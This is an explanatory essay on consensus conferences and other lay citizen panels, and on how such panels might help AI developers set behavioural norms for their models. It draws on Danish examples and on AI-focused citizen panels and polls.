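# Consensus conferences on AI behaviour: how lay panels could set norms for AI models, and whether their conclusions hold

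## Lay panels, model norms and what it means for a finding to transfer

A consensus conference is a public event at which a lay panel of about 10 to 16 people questions experts on a disputed subject and then writes a report on which all its members agree. The organisers look for panel members with no special expertise or stake in the subject. Over earlier weekends, the panel learns about the subject and prepares its questions. The organisers also set the charge, the question or task the panel must address. The experts and interested parties who answer the panel's questions are its witnesses. In *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical evaluation of the format, consensus means a shared understanding that the members reach through discussion, not by majority vote or by trading concessions.

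Organisers usually pick the panel by lot, within categories such as sex, so that it roughly reflects the diversity of the population. Hendriks (2005) points out in *Lay Citizen Deliberations* that nobody expects so few people to be a statistical sample.

Most of these conferences have dealt with new technologies, especially gene technology, but the procedure isn't limited to them. A company that makes an AI assistant could ask a lay panel how the assistant should behave, and then try to turn the answer into a rule that the assistant follows. But it is hard to know how far an answer agreed on by a dozen or so people applies beyond their panel.

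### From medical experts to lay citizens

The name "consensus conference" predates the lay panel. American health officials and researchers had already developed the "consensus development conference" for experts to assess medical technologies. Hendriks dates it to 1977, while the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), a comparative study of several hundred citizen panels, traces it to the 1960s.

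Denmark held consensus conferences on medical questions before it tried them with lay people. According to Jorgensen, in *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark*, the Danes borrowed the format from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, and held their first conference in November 1983, on the early detection of breast cancer. On the first day of these three-day events, experts presented about 15 papers. On the second, a separate panel questioned them and then wrote a statement, often working into the night, which it presented the next morning. The panel included journalists, politicians and patient representatives as well as doctors and academics. It was therefore not limited to specialists, though most members had a profession or office relevant to the subject.

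The Danish Board of Technology ran the first conference with a lay panel in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The Danish parliament had set up the Board two years earlier to stimulate public debate about technology. The Board kept the public questioning and the written statement but changed who asked the questions. According to Hendriks, the change was meant to show policymakers the social setting a new technology would enter and to start an informed national debate about it. By 2005, organisers in sixteen countries had held at least fifty such conferences. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the Board held more than twenty before the Danish government dissolved it in 2011.

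Replacing the medical panel with a lay panel also changed what the report could be evidence of. A medical panel's conclusion about whether x-ray screening catches cancers early enough to help is a claim about patients, and a later clinical trial can show it to be wrong. A lay panel's report on gene technology contains some claims of that kind, but it is mainly about what informed citizens would accept and on what terms, which no trial can settle.

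### Other kinds of mini-public

Political scientists use the term "mini-public" for a small group of citizens who are chosen to reflect a population and who deliberate on a public question. The consensus conference is one kind of mini-public, and much of what researchers know about lay deliberation comes from other kinds.

A citizens' jury is a group of roughly 12 to 25 people that hears witnesses on a set question and usually votes. Ned Crosby devised it in the United States in 1971. A citizens' assembly is much larger and sits for months. The Canadian province of British Columbia held the first in 2004, to consider a new electoral system. A deliberative poll surveys a large sample before and after a short period of briefing and small-group discussion, and its participants write nothing together.

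| Kind of mini-public | Average size | Average meeting time | Who sets the questions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 people | 4 days | The panel, within the organisers' charge | An agreed report |
| Citizens' jury | 34 people | 4.1 days | The commissioning body | Recommendations, usually after a vote |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 people | 18.8 days | The commissioning body | A detailed report, usually adopted by majority vote |
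| Deliberative poll | 226 people | 1.6 days | The organisers, who write the questionnaire | Survey results from before and after |

The OECD's averages cover only exercises that a public authority commissioned. Two of them may mislead. The average jury is larger than the classic size because Canadian and Australian organisers run a larger version, typically with 36 to 45 people. The OECD gives four days for a Danish consensus conference, while Hendriks counts eight because she adds two preparatory weekends to the four-day event.

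For a question about AI, the column on who sets the questions may matter most. Involve's *Consensus Conference*, a guide to the method, notes that the panel has more control over the subject matter and the witnesses than is common in citizens' juries or deliberative polls. A developer that writes all the questions will learn what people think about the issues it already had in mind, but a panel with more control may raise others, such as whether an assistant should have a certain kind of conversation at all.

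Another kind of lay panel is the planning cell, which Peter Dienel developed in Germany in the 1970s. Several panels of about 25 people follow the same four-day programme, and the organisers combine their results in one report.

A panel's name is an unreliable guide to its design. Several British "citizens' assemblies" had the size and length of citizens' juries, and the OECD reclassified them as such. Differences in design also limit how far evidence about one kind of panel applies to another. If 226 people change their answers to a questionnaire after a weekend of discussion, that is evidence that informed opinion differs from uninformed opinion, but much weaker evidence that 16 people drafting a text together would reach the same conclusions.

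### Model norms and where developers write them down

An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT runs on a model, a program trained on a very large amount of text. A model norm is a rule or principle for how a model should behave, such as when it should refuse a request or admit uncertainty. A model specification is the document in which a developer sets out its model norms. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its specification a constitution, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the name Model Spec. Google DeepMind has no single equivalent for its Gemini models, but *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (Frazier, 2026) suggests that the company's policy guidelines come closest.

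These documents are long, and much of their content is general. One norm in Anthropic's constitution, quoted by Frazier, is that Claude should attend to the user's wellbeing, "giving appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", and not only to what the user wants at that moment. In Anthropic's example, a user writes that their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Anthropic wants Claude to do this without being paternalistic.

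OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls the document "our public description of how we want our models to behave" and says it has been reorganised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as requiring the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

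Few people would object to either norm, but somebody has to decide how far each should go. It isn't obvious how much weight a model should give to the flourishing of someone who has asked only for working code. Some users would welcome a kind word about the boss, and others would find it an intrusion. Truthfulness about uncertainty raises a similar difficulty, since a model that attached a doubt to nearly every sentence would be of little use.

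### How a document shapes a model

A norm affects a model's behaviour only once the developer trains the model to follow it. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict which words are likely to come next. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of "Once upon a", which most likely continues with "time". Prediction alone is a poor guide to conduct, because the most likely continuation of a request for a drug recipe may be the recipe. Developers therefore train the model further so that its answers reflect principles such as being helpful or avoiding harm. Researchers call this alignment.

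The specification enters at this later stage. Azar (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Synthetic data is text that the developer generates for training, such as sample conversations in which an assistant behaves as the document prescribes. Ranking responses means comparing several possible answers to the same request and marking which fits the document better. Training on either kind of material adjusts the numbers inside the model so that answers in keeping with the norms become more likely. Any effect a rule has comes through this training, so the model need not look the rule up before it replies.

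That effect is incomplete. OpenAI concedes that the models it has in service "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a remark quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the October revision. In the preface to *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. Persuading a developer to adopt a new norm therefore changes a document first, and changes a model only to the extent that training succeeds.

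### Why ask the public, and why not simply run a survey

At present, a small number of employees choose these norms. Frazier objects that they do so behind closed doors, that their views and experiences do not represent the United States, let alone users worldwide, and that their choices affect billions of people. A developer could consult a lay panel because it accepts that criticism on grounds of fairness, but it could also have a practical reason. Knowing how to build a model does not help its staff judge how frank an assistant should be with a frightened patient, and a nurse or a bus driver may judge that as well as an engineer. The OECD recommends deliberation among citizens for questions of this kind, which pose dilemmas about values or involve trade-offs.

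A respectable argument against seeking a single public answer is that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about many contested questions, so a developer might do better to build a model that each user can steer. Frazier's research agenda considers this view and describes a narrower role for the public, setting the limits within which models may differ. The argument changes the panel's task more than it removes the need for a panel, because someone still has to decide what a model should do when the user has expressed no preference, or when one person's preference would harm someone else.

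An ordinary survey is cheaper than a consensus conference and can reach thousands of people, in proportions that match the population. But it collects answers even from people who had no view before they were asked. On an unfamiliar subject, that may be many of them, and their answers could depend a good deal on how the question is worded or what they last heard in the news. AI assistants are more familiar now than gene technology was to most Danes in 1987, but using one every day does not teach people about the choices behind it. A user may not know, for example, that a more cautious model will also refuse more harmless requests, or that someone had to decide how the model would talk about suicide.

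Sceptics and supporters of lay panels disagree about what public opinion is. Hendriks, who interviewed more than seventy people involved in policy, found that sceptics tend to think of it as the sum of fixed individual preferences. If they are right, a good survey can measure it, while a panel of 16 costs a lot and measures it badly. The case for panels assumes instead that people form some of their preferences only as they learn about a subject and argue over it with others. That assumption is plausible for norms of AI behaviour, but it also means that a view formed during a conference may partly reflect that conference's particular witnesses and more forceful members.

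### Three ways in which a finding may transfer

A panel's conclusion transfers if it still holds outside the conference that produced it. Clinical trials can't check judgements about values, but there are three other places to look for a test of a norm of AI behaviour. The examples that follow are invented.

*Agreement between panels* is how far separate panels with the same charge reach the same conclusions. A panel in Leeds might conclude that an assistant should say so whenever it is unsure of a medical answer, while a panel in Cardiff decides that it should do so only if the doubt could change what the patient does next. Groups this small can be expected to differ somewhat. If they differ a great deal, the developer has learned about the particular panellists but little about the public. Close agreement would be more encouraging but not conclusive, since two panels that hear the same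 one-sided witnesses may well make the same mistake.

*Fidelity of translation* is how closely a rule, and the model a developer trains on it, match what the panel meant. The developer might turn the Leeds conclusion into an instruction to state uncertainty in medical answers, and end up with a model that attaches the same warning to a question about sticking plasters as to one about chest pain. The meaning can change when someone rewrites the report as a rule, and again in training. Agreement between panels doesn't prevent this, because a model could learn the wrong thing even from a sentence that ten panels had endorsed.

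*Stability after experience* is how far people keep to a conclusion once they have seen or used the behaviour it concerns. Members of the Leeds panel might use the new assistant for a month, grow tired of its expressions of doubt and wish they had asked for fewer. Their later opinion will often be better informed. But people can also come to like an assistant that reassures them when it shouldn't, and in that case the judgement they made beforehand, after hearing the witnesses, may be the better one to keep.

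## How a consensus conference runs, from recruitment to public report

A lay panel's conclusions depend partly on who sits on it, what its members read beforehand and which witnesses they hear, so readers need to know how the panel worked to judge whether those conclusions would hold elsewhere. The Danish Board of Technology developed a standard procedure, and organisers abroad have mostly kept its outline. The Board's March 1999 conference on genetically modified food is a good example because its record is unusually full. An Italian translation of the panel's report, *Documento finale della Conferenza di Consenso sui cibi geneticamente modificati* (Danish Board of Technology, 1999), lists the members, witnesses, questions and answers.

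### Topic and planning committee

Each year the Board asked members of parliament, organisations, businesses and citizens for topic ideas, and received well over a hundred, according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*. The Board's governors cut these to 20, staff wrote a two-page report on each, and the governors then picked six or seven for the following year. The research minister appointed all eleven governors, seven of them on the recommendation of bodies such as trade unions, employers and local authorities. Only one or two projects a year became consensus conferences. According to the Board's own description of the method, a suitable topic was of current interest, required expert knowledge, had clear limits and raised unresolved questions about attitudes.

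In 1999, genetically modified food was gaining ground in Danish supermarkets while much of the public remained sceptical. The Danish Board of Technology wanted to know why the scepticism persisted and how Danes should deal with such food, and it asked the panel to examine the subject broadly. A panel's charge can also be more specific. For its 1995 conference on gene therapy, the Board wanted to know whether lay people thought Denmark should allow the treatment at all (Danish Board of Technology, *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, 1995).

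An organiser can also raise a topic too late. In November 1997, the French government announced a conference on genetically modified crops and said in the same press release that farmers could start growing a modified maize (Marris and Joly, 1999, *Between Consensus and Citizens*). Environmental groups accused it of presenting the public with a fait accompli. The accusation had merit because the government had already settled the most visible question, although the panel could still influence the rules for later crops.

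Once the Board had a topic, its staff assembled a planning committee. According to Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, it usually had six to eight professional experts, whose main task was to keep the project balanced between disciplines. A practitioners' manual from UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University, suggests five or six people, including interested parties. The committee sets the criteria for choosing the panel, checks the background paper and proposes possible witnesses. It has no say over the panel's conclusions, but it influences who testifies, because a panel is unlikely to ask for a witness it has never heard of. Hendriks found that giving interest groups seats on the committee exposes the procedure to partisan pressure. It can also make those groups more willing to support the procedure.

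### Recruiting the panel

The Board invited a random sample of adults, for example 1,000. From those who wanted to take part, it chose 14 who differed as much as possible in age, sex, education, occupation and place of residence. The UNU-CRIS manual suggests sending 2,000 letters, each with an application form and a two-week deadline. In earlier years the Board had advertised in newspapers and asked volunteers to write in with their reasons (Richard Sclove, Context Institute, 1995).

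Letters sent to people chosen at random reach some who would never answer an advertisement, but the panel still consists of volunteers. Someone willing to give up several weekends to discuss gene technology is probably more curious, and perhaps more confident, than a neighbour who throws the letter away. Balancing the panel by age and education doesn't correct for this difference. The Board also tried to screen out "hidden experts", Blok's term for applicants who knew too much about the subject to serve as lay members.

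The 1999 panel had seven women and seven men, judging by their first names. Members lived across Zealand, Funen and Jutland, the three main parts of Denmark, but five of the 14 lived in or around Aarhus. Two came from the suburbs of Copenhagen and none from the city.

### The background paper and the two weekends

A journalist usually writes the background paper, and the planning committee comments on the drafts. The panel receives the paper about two weeks before its first meeting. For many members it will be the first thing they read on the subject, so they may never think of an option it leaves out. A longer paper doesn't solve the problem, because some members won't read all of it, as the UNU-CRIS manual warns.

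The organisers plan the first weekend, when members listen to introductory talks, list what worries or interests them and sort the results into six to eight themes. The panel sets the agenda for the second weekend, about a month later, when members turn the themes into precise questions and discuss which witnesses could answer them. A facilitator runs both meetings. Hendriks adds that this person should not be an expert on the topic, presumably because an expert would find it hard not to teach.

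The panel doesn't always take control so smoothly. Members may run out of time and finish their questions between meetings, or a facilitator may nudge them towards questions that are easy to answer. Some organisers have opened the first weekend by asking members to describe their core values, so that they would understand one another's positions later. According to the manual, some members were reluctant to reveal personal beliefs to people they had just met.

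### Seven questions and thirteen witnesses

The 1999 panel arrived at seven main questions, most of them with several parts. In shortened form, they were:

1. How far does producing genetically modified food disturb natural cycles, and can anyone reverse unwanted effects?
2. What does it do to the environment, and how can society make sure that research into the risks is independent, competent and open to the public?
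3. How does eating it affect the human body?
4. How can society prevent a few companies from controlling the market, and what about the needs of developing countries?
5. How can licensing and inspection be both competent and independent?
6. How can consumers learn whether, why and how far a producer has modified a food?
7. What should the law lay down about liability, penalties and compensation?

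A food safety authority would probably have started with the third question and might never have asked the fourth. More than half the questions on the list are about companies, regulators and courts, and whether the public can trust them.

The panel has less control over its witnesses than over the questions. The UNU-CRIS manual says in its overview that the panel selects the witnesses, but in its detailed timetable the planning committee makes the final decision, five weeks before the conference, on who will answer which question. The Board says that citizens "participate in choosing the experts". A panel can therefore ask for a kind of expertise, and often for a particular person, but the organisers draw up the list and issue the invitations. Each witness receives a briefing on the panel's questions and submits a written paper two weeks before the hearing.

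Thirteen witnesses appeared in 1999. Five were researchers, including one who worked on ethics, and three were officials from the agencies responsible for food and nature. Four came from organisations with public positions to defend: Greenpeace, the environmental group NOAH, the organic farming association and the Consumer Council. The only company witness was the head of the patent department at Danisco Ingredients. That expertise was useful for a question about patents, but it meant industry had just one witness when the panel discussed monopolies. At other conferences, the imbalance may run the other way. Health Canada's guide to public involvement mentions an evaluation of a Danish panel which found that advocates of the public interest had not been assertive enough.

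### The public hearing

The conference traditionally lasts three days, and anyone may attend. On the first day, the witnesses answer the panel's questions in prepared talks, and the presentations and questioning can take six to eight hours. That evening, the panel meets in private to decide which questions remain open. On the second day, the panel questions individual witnesses again, and the audience may then join in. A moderator keeps time. Organisers choose venues to attract attention. Some conferences have met in national parliaments, and the Board held its gene therapy conference in a Copenhagen theatre.

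By the end of the hearing, the panel should know which facts the witnesses agree on, which they dispute and why, though it may not get that far. The 1999 panel wanted to know how much toxin insect-resistant crops produce, because it thought the case for growing them in Denmark would be weaker if the amount exceeded the amount of pesticide farmers normally used. After two days of questioning, it still had no clear figure. It did conclude that the witnesses disagreed about the dangers to nature partly for ideological reasons, and not only because they read the science differently.

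### Writing, reading aloud and correcting

When the hearing closes, the panel withdraws with the facilitator and a scribe. Its members discuss a first draft late in the evening, and small groups then polish the answers to each question. They look for wording that everyone can accept, and leave some things out to reach it. Marris and Joly put the time available at about 24 hours. In the traditional schedule the panel writes late into the night, sometimes until early morning, and the last person to object may give in from tiredness. Organisers can avoid this by adding a day. The Board seems to have done so in 1999, since the witnesses answered questions on the first two days and the panel presented its report on the fourth.

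The panel writes its report in private. Blok, who studied a later Danish conference, notes that no record of the panel's discussions exists and that researchers had no access to them. Privacy probably makes it easier for members to change their minds, but it also means that outsiders have only the report itself from which to work out why the panel included a given sentence.

On the last day the panel reads its report aloud to the witnesses, the press and the audience. The witnesses may clear up misunderstandings and correct factual errors, but not change the panel's opinions. Hendriks reports that at some conferences the witnesses have a right of reply, after which the panel may revise its text. The Board then printed the report with the witnesses' papers and sent it to members of parliament.

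The rule about factual errors can be hard to apply. The 1999 report says that the toxins in modified crops probably have unwanted effects on useful organisms. A witness who thought "probably" should be "possibly" could present that as a correction of fact. The panel might reply that it had heard the evidence and could decide for itself how much doubt to express.

### What the 1999 panel concluded

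The panel found that genetically modified food offered consumers few or no direct advantages, but it would not rule out that some might appear later. It therefore asked for strict rules rather than a complete ban, with a separate decision on each product. It said no licence should last more than seven years without a fresh review.

European labelling rules at the time covered only genetic modification that could be detected in the finished product. The panel thought consumers also wanted to know whether the producer had used gene technology at any stage, and it recommended labels showing how and to what extent the producer had used it.

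The panel concluded that producers should be liable for any damage to health or the environment. Since it would be hard in practice to prove which producer had caused the damage, the panel proposed that every producer pay into a common fund, which would compensate for damage without a long court fight over who was to blame.

These recommendations are more specific than most survey answers could be, because each combines a value with something the panel had learned about how the law or the market worked. But if a witness was wrong about the law, the recommendation may fail even though the value behind it still stands. Politicians may also take only the general message. Ten days after the conference, the environment minister cited the report in parliament as a sign that the public's view was nuanced, according to the official record of the debate, Folketingstidende's *Første behandling af beslutningsforslag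 nr. B 90* (1999).

### Whom the panel believes

Lay people who question experts may end up repeating them. Marris and Joly cite critics of Britain's first consensus conference, on plant biotechnology in 1994, who argued that the method reinforces the distinction between expert and lay knowledge and makes non-scientific arguments look less legitimate. Blok's case study of a Danish conference in May 2003 suggests something more complicated.

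The subject was environmental economics, which puts a monetary value on environmental benefits and damage so that policymakers can weigh them against costs. It was already political, as the Danish government had promised "more environment for money" and had set up an institute for such calculations under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom many environmentalists distrusted. To avoid a simple for-or-against debate, the Board asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses. Its background paper opened with the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential.

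Of the 19 witnesses, nine were economists by training, and seven of those specialised in environmental economics. They established their authority partly by stressing that economists agreed on the basic principles and by attributing much of the uncertainty in their results to gaps in the natural sciences. One also argued that an uncertain number was better than none, because politicians might otherwise ignore the environment altogether. The programme added to their authority by separating technical questions, which economists mostly answered, from ethical ones, which mostly went to other witnesses. This made the method look like a neutral calculation to which politicians would add values afterwards.

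The witnesses who did most to upset this division could argue with the economists on technical grounds. A natural scientist said that the economists' idea of uncertainty was too narrow because it left out dangers nobody had thought of yet. An environmental sociologist, who had worked with the surveys economists use to find out what people would pay for a cleaner environment, attacked the discount rate. This is the percentage by which a cost or benefit counts for less for each year it lies in the future. For example, damage of 1 million kroner in fifty years would count as about 228,000 kroner today at a rate of 3%, and as about 54,000 at 6%. The sociologist proposed a rate of zero, at which future damage counts in full, knowing that this would undermine the whole calculation. The economists had to defend their own rates in front of the panel, which made it obvious that they did not agree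 on one.

Blok thought that the representatives of the Ethical Council and of a nature conservation group had less effect because the economists could dismiss their objections as vague. If he is right, a panel that hears technical experts on one side and moral critics on the other has not really heard both sides, because neither can test what the other says.

The panel concluded that environmental economics could be a useful tool if analysts stated their uncertainties openly, worked with other disciplines and left policy goals to politicians. The report summed up the panel's attitude as "money isn't everything—our environment is precious". The Board's coordinator told Blok that panel members had lost some respect for the economists, who seemed unable to listen to their concerns. In an informal survey afterwards, some of the economists made the same complaint about the panel.

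This panel's independence is hard to judge. It did not defer to the largest and most technically confident group of witnesses, which suggests some independence. But parts of the sociologist's talk, on ethics and on the difference between a consumer and a citizen, reappeared in the report almost word for word. The panel may have deferred to the sociologist instead, or its members may already have held that view and been glad to find someone who could put it well. Blok attended the hearing, read the documents and interviewed the coordinator, but he can't tell which happened because he had no access to the discussions in which the panel chose its words.

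The Board's own influence is also hard to measure. Blok thinks its opening assumption that the method was here to stay helped to produce the qualified yes, because a flat rejection would have seemed unrealistic to people who had just read it. He also notes that no ecological economist testified, although Denmark had several, and nobody knows whether hearing from one would have changed the result.

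He advises organisers to leave the framing open, to choose witnesses with different backgrounds and values, and to look for people who combine technical knowledge with an interest in the ethical questions. That seems sound. A panel has to depend on its witnesses to learn, but it can avoid depending on any single one if others can challenge that witness on the same subject. The study also suggests that two panels with the same charge could reach different conclusions because only one of them heard a gifted sociologist.

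### How it differs from a focus group

Companies already use focus groups to consult ordinary people about their products. In a typical session, a moderator takes eight or ten people through questions that the client has approved. The session lasts an hour or two and is closed to the public, and a researcher later writes up what the participants said. This is a sensible way to find out how people react to a design or a slogan.

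In a consensus conference, the panel decides on the key points of the debate, according to Involve. The sponsor chooses the topic, but the panel may ask questions the sponsor would rather avoid, as a seed company might have felt about the fourth question in 1999. Witnesses answer in public, where journalists and rival experts can hear them. The sponsor therefore can't keep the answers private, as it could with a focus group by not publishing the results.

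The greatest difference from a focus group may be who writes the report. A researcher who summarises a focus group decides which remarks were typical and what they meant, and the participants may never see the result. A lay panel writes its own report, so its members have to agree on what each sentence means and then defend the text in front of the witnesses. The report may be clumsier as a result, but it gives the members' views without an outsider's interpretation. An organiser who drops any of these features may still run a useful event, but its findings will be closer to those of a focus group.

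### Time and money

Panel members give about eight days, spread over roughly three months. The organisers need much longer. Hendriks gives a range of six to eighteen months for preparation. The UNU-CRIS manual gives an average of twelve months for the whole process, or about seven on a compressed schedule. Sclove reported that the Danes could do it in six months, though the Board generally expected it to take about a year.

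The French organisers had only six months, because their government had promised to finish the consultation before July 1998. The conference therefore took place in June, when it had to compete for press attention with the football World Cup, which France was hosting, and the approaching summer holidays.

Hendriks estimated in 2005 that one conference cost between $70,000 and $200,000, depending on travel and accommodation. Much of the remaining money goes on staff, recruitment, the venue and printing. For a panel of 14, the total is about $5,000 to $14,000 per member. According to Heierbacher, the Board received about $1.7 million a year from the state and set aside a third of it for technology assessment. A conference at the top of Hendriks's range would have used about a third of that allocation.

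Germany's planning cells cost far less per person than consensus conferences. Hendriks put the cost of a project with eight cells and about 200 citizens at $180,000 to $240,000, or roughly $1,000 per person. Part of the saving comes from repeating the same programme across cells, with topics and speakers that the citizens don't choose.

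## Putting a question about AI behaviour to a lay panel

A Danish panel that wanted labels on genetically modified food could address its report to parliament, which had the power to require them. A panel on how an AI assistant should behave would mostly be addressing the company that develops it. The law sets some limits, but the company decides how its assistant talks and can change this several times a year. The company can act on a panel's report only if the report makes clear what the model should do, and that depends a good deal on the question the panel is given.

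### Choosing the charge

A panel asked "How should AI be governed?" would probably make proposals about regulators, laws and public education. A government might act on them, but a developer could agree with them all and still not know what its assistant should say.

The question "What should an assistant value?" is closer to the subject of a model specification. A panel might answer with honesty, kindness and respect for privacy. Such answers have some use, because rules can't cover every situation and a model needs general guidance for the rest. But endorsing both honesty and kindness doesn't settle what an assistant should tell someone who asks whether their novel is any good.

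A narrower question is, "When an assistant is unsure of a fact, should it give its best guess or say that it does not know?" It describes a situation and asks what the assistant should do, so the answer can become a norm for the model. One rough test of a question is whether two people could later read the same conversation and agree on whether the assistant had followed the panel's answer. They could usually agree on whether it had admitted to not knowing a museum's opening hours, but would have more trouble agreeing on whether it had been kind.

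A narrow charge also rests on more assumptions. This one assumes that people will go on asking assistants factual questions, and it offers only two responses, leaving out others such as giving the guess with a warning or suggesting a better source. Organisers can't avoid all assumptions, but they can let the panel add responses and criticise the question.

### A worked example

The conference described here is invented. A developer pays an independent organisation to recruit 14 lay people, who receive this charge:

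> When an AI assistant is unsure of a fact, should it give its best guess or say that it does not know? Does your answer depend on the subject, who is asking or what that person might do next? You may recommend a different response or tell us that we have asked the wrong question.

An assistant is "unsure" here if the answer it would give has a fair chance of being wrong, however confident the wording. The background paper would have to explain how that can happen. A model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one. Developers call this a hallucination, but many people who use assistants don't know the term or why it happens.

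A deliberative poll on chatbots shows how hard it is to teach lay people what a hallucination is. Researchers at Stanford University ran it in October 2023 with Meta, which owns Facebook and makes its own AI assistant. In the United States, 34% of participants could say what a hallucination was beforehand, and 50% could after a weekend of discussion, with the answer in their briefing materials (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The figure rose from 40% to 60% in Germany, but only from 25% to 33% in Brazil. A consensus conference has more time to explain the idea, and the panel in this example could hardly do its work without understanding it.

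The paper should also cover:

- how developers test whether a model's expressions of confidence match how often it is right
- how many correct answers people would lose if the assistant held back more often
- what people ask assistants about, and how easily they could check the answers
- how readers react to expressions of doubt
- what the developer's model specification already requires, and how reliably training achieves it.

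The organisers might propose eight witnesses, whom the panel could add to or replace.

| Witness | What the panel could learn | Interest to declare |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer from the developer | How the company trains the model to answer or hold back | Works for the sponsor |
| Independent researcher who tests models | How often the model is wrong when it sounds sure | May need the developer's permission for some tests |
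| Psychologist who studies warnings | Whether people notice expressions of doubt and act on them | May favour their own theory |
| Pharmacist | What happens when patients act on a wrong answer, or get none | Belongs to a profession that assistants may compete with |
| Reference librarian | How to say "I don't know" and still be helpful | Works for a service that assistants may replace |
| Adviser at a charity for people on low incomes | What a refusal to guess costs someone who can't pay for advice | Speaks for one group of users |
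| Consumer lawyer | Who bears the loss when a guess is wrong | Represents people who sue companies |
| Campaigner against relying on assistants for facts | Whether the charge starts from the wrong place | Has a public position to defend |

The independent researcher matters most to the balance of the list, because a campaigner who can't dispute the engineer's figures may be as easy to dismiss as the moral critics were at the 2003 Danish conference on environmental economics.

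After the second weekend, the panel might arrive at six questions:

1. How can the assistant be wrong without any sign of it in the answer, and can the developer detect this?
2. How often would its best guess be right, and on which subjects would it do worst?
3. What do people do when it says that it does not know?
4. Do they notice an expression of doubt, and do they still notice it the twentieth time?
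5. Should it be more careful when a mistake could hurt someone, and how could it recognise such a case?
6. Who gains if the assistant always has an answer, and who pays when the answer is wrong?

The developer could have written the first five questions itself. A sponsor is likely to leave out a question like the sixth, because it concerns the company's income as well as its product.

### What lay panels on AI have recommended

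The best-known lay panels on AI have had much broader remits than AI behaviour, except for two British citizens' juries on whether AI systems should explain their decisions. The People's Panel on AI met in England in November 2023, alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. According to *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), a notice from HVM, the company that ran the discussions, 12 randomly selected people were to attend public events about AI and give "their verdict on AI". Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for a public say in how organisations use data, organised the panel.

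A larger panel met in Belgium over three weekends in early 2024. The foreign ministry sent 16,200 invitations, received 1,170 positive replies and selected 60 people. It asked them how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities AI carried, and what governments and companies should concentrate on over the next five years. In Ireland, IPPOSI, an organisation that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, convened a citizens' jury of 24 people, which considered AI in health care between September and December 2024.

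Most of the recommendations from these three panels are about institutions. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists all seven of the People's Panel's recommendations, including a global governing body for AI, a system of British governance with citizens at its centre, and training for workers whose jobs change. The Belgian panel wanted more European investment and international agreements on AI. It also thought the European Union's AI Act was wrong to treat deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as a low risk. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reported that the Irish jury called for a statutory regulator with powers to license AI in health care and impose penalties, and for a separate commissioner to handle complaints.

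Fewer recommendations address how a system should behave, and these tend to be general. The Irish jury said that AI in health care "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them". The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) reports in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* that its panel wanted people involved throughout any high-risk decision, such as a diagnosis or a loan, and not only at the end. The panel also said that AI must not prescribe medication on its own. The People's Panel suggested that models keep a record, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that others could examine after a failure.

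A developer could fairly easily turn the Belgian statement about medication into a model norm. The Irish principle would be harder to adapt because it is mainly an instruction to hospitals. An assistant that answers a patient's question may be working alongside a doctor or replacing one, depending on whether the patient then consults a doctor.

Blaming the panels for this would be unfair, because they answered the questions they received. The Belgian organisers had deliberately steered their panel away from technical details that might soon be out of date. The same worry is reasonable for model norms. A recommendation about a particular button or setting may not last a year, but people will probably need to know how far they can trust an answer for as long as they use assistants.

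### Two polls on how a system should behave

The subjects of the Stanford polls are much closer to norms for AI models than those of the lay panels. In the 2023 poll, 1,545 people in four countries considered 38 proposals about chatbots, each with arguments for and against. They talked in small video groups moderated by software and put questions to panels of experts with competing views. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same surveys before and after the event without joining the discussions.

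The table gives the percentage of participants who supported some of the proposals before and after the event, rounded to whole numbers.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot should tell users that it is a bot every time it responds | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
| It should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
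| It should be as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| If designed as an assistant, it should be able to say things some people might find offensive | 45 → 37 | 33 → 33 | 38 → 41 | 42 → 38 |
| If meant for information, it should put predictable answers before edgy ones | 71 → 76 | 63 → 75 | 70 → 75 | 71 → 76 |
| It should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

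Participants mostly accepted behaviour they might otherwise have disliked as long as the user knew about it, but they did not want constant reminders. American support for telling users in every response that they were talking to a bot fell by almost half, while support for doing so periodically or at registration rose. A panel on uncertainty might look for a similar balance, though an expression of doubt may be new and important in each answer, unlike a repeated notice that the user is talking to a bot.

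Opinion can shift because people form a view for the first time or because they change their minds. In Germany, support for predictable answers rose by 12 percentage points, while the share who answered "don't know" fell by 11 and the share who disagreed hardly moved, so most of the change probably came from people who had been undecided. In Brazil, opposition to the use of past conversations rose from 43% to 57% and support fell by 11 points, with almost no change in the "don't knows", so some people must have dropped their earlier support.

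These changes are among participants only and aren't adjusted for the control group. Fewer than one in ten of the people first surveyed took part. Chang and colleagues regard the results, weighted by age, sex and education, as representative of each country's population, but such weighting can't show what the others would have thought after a weekend of discussion.

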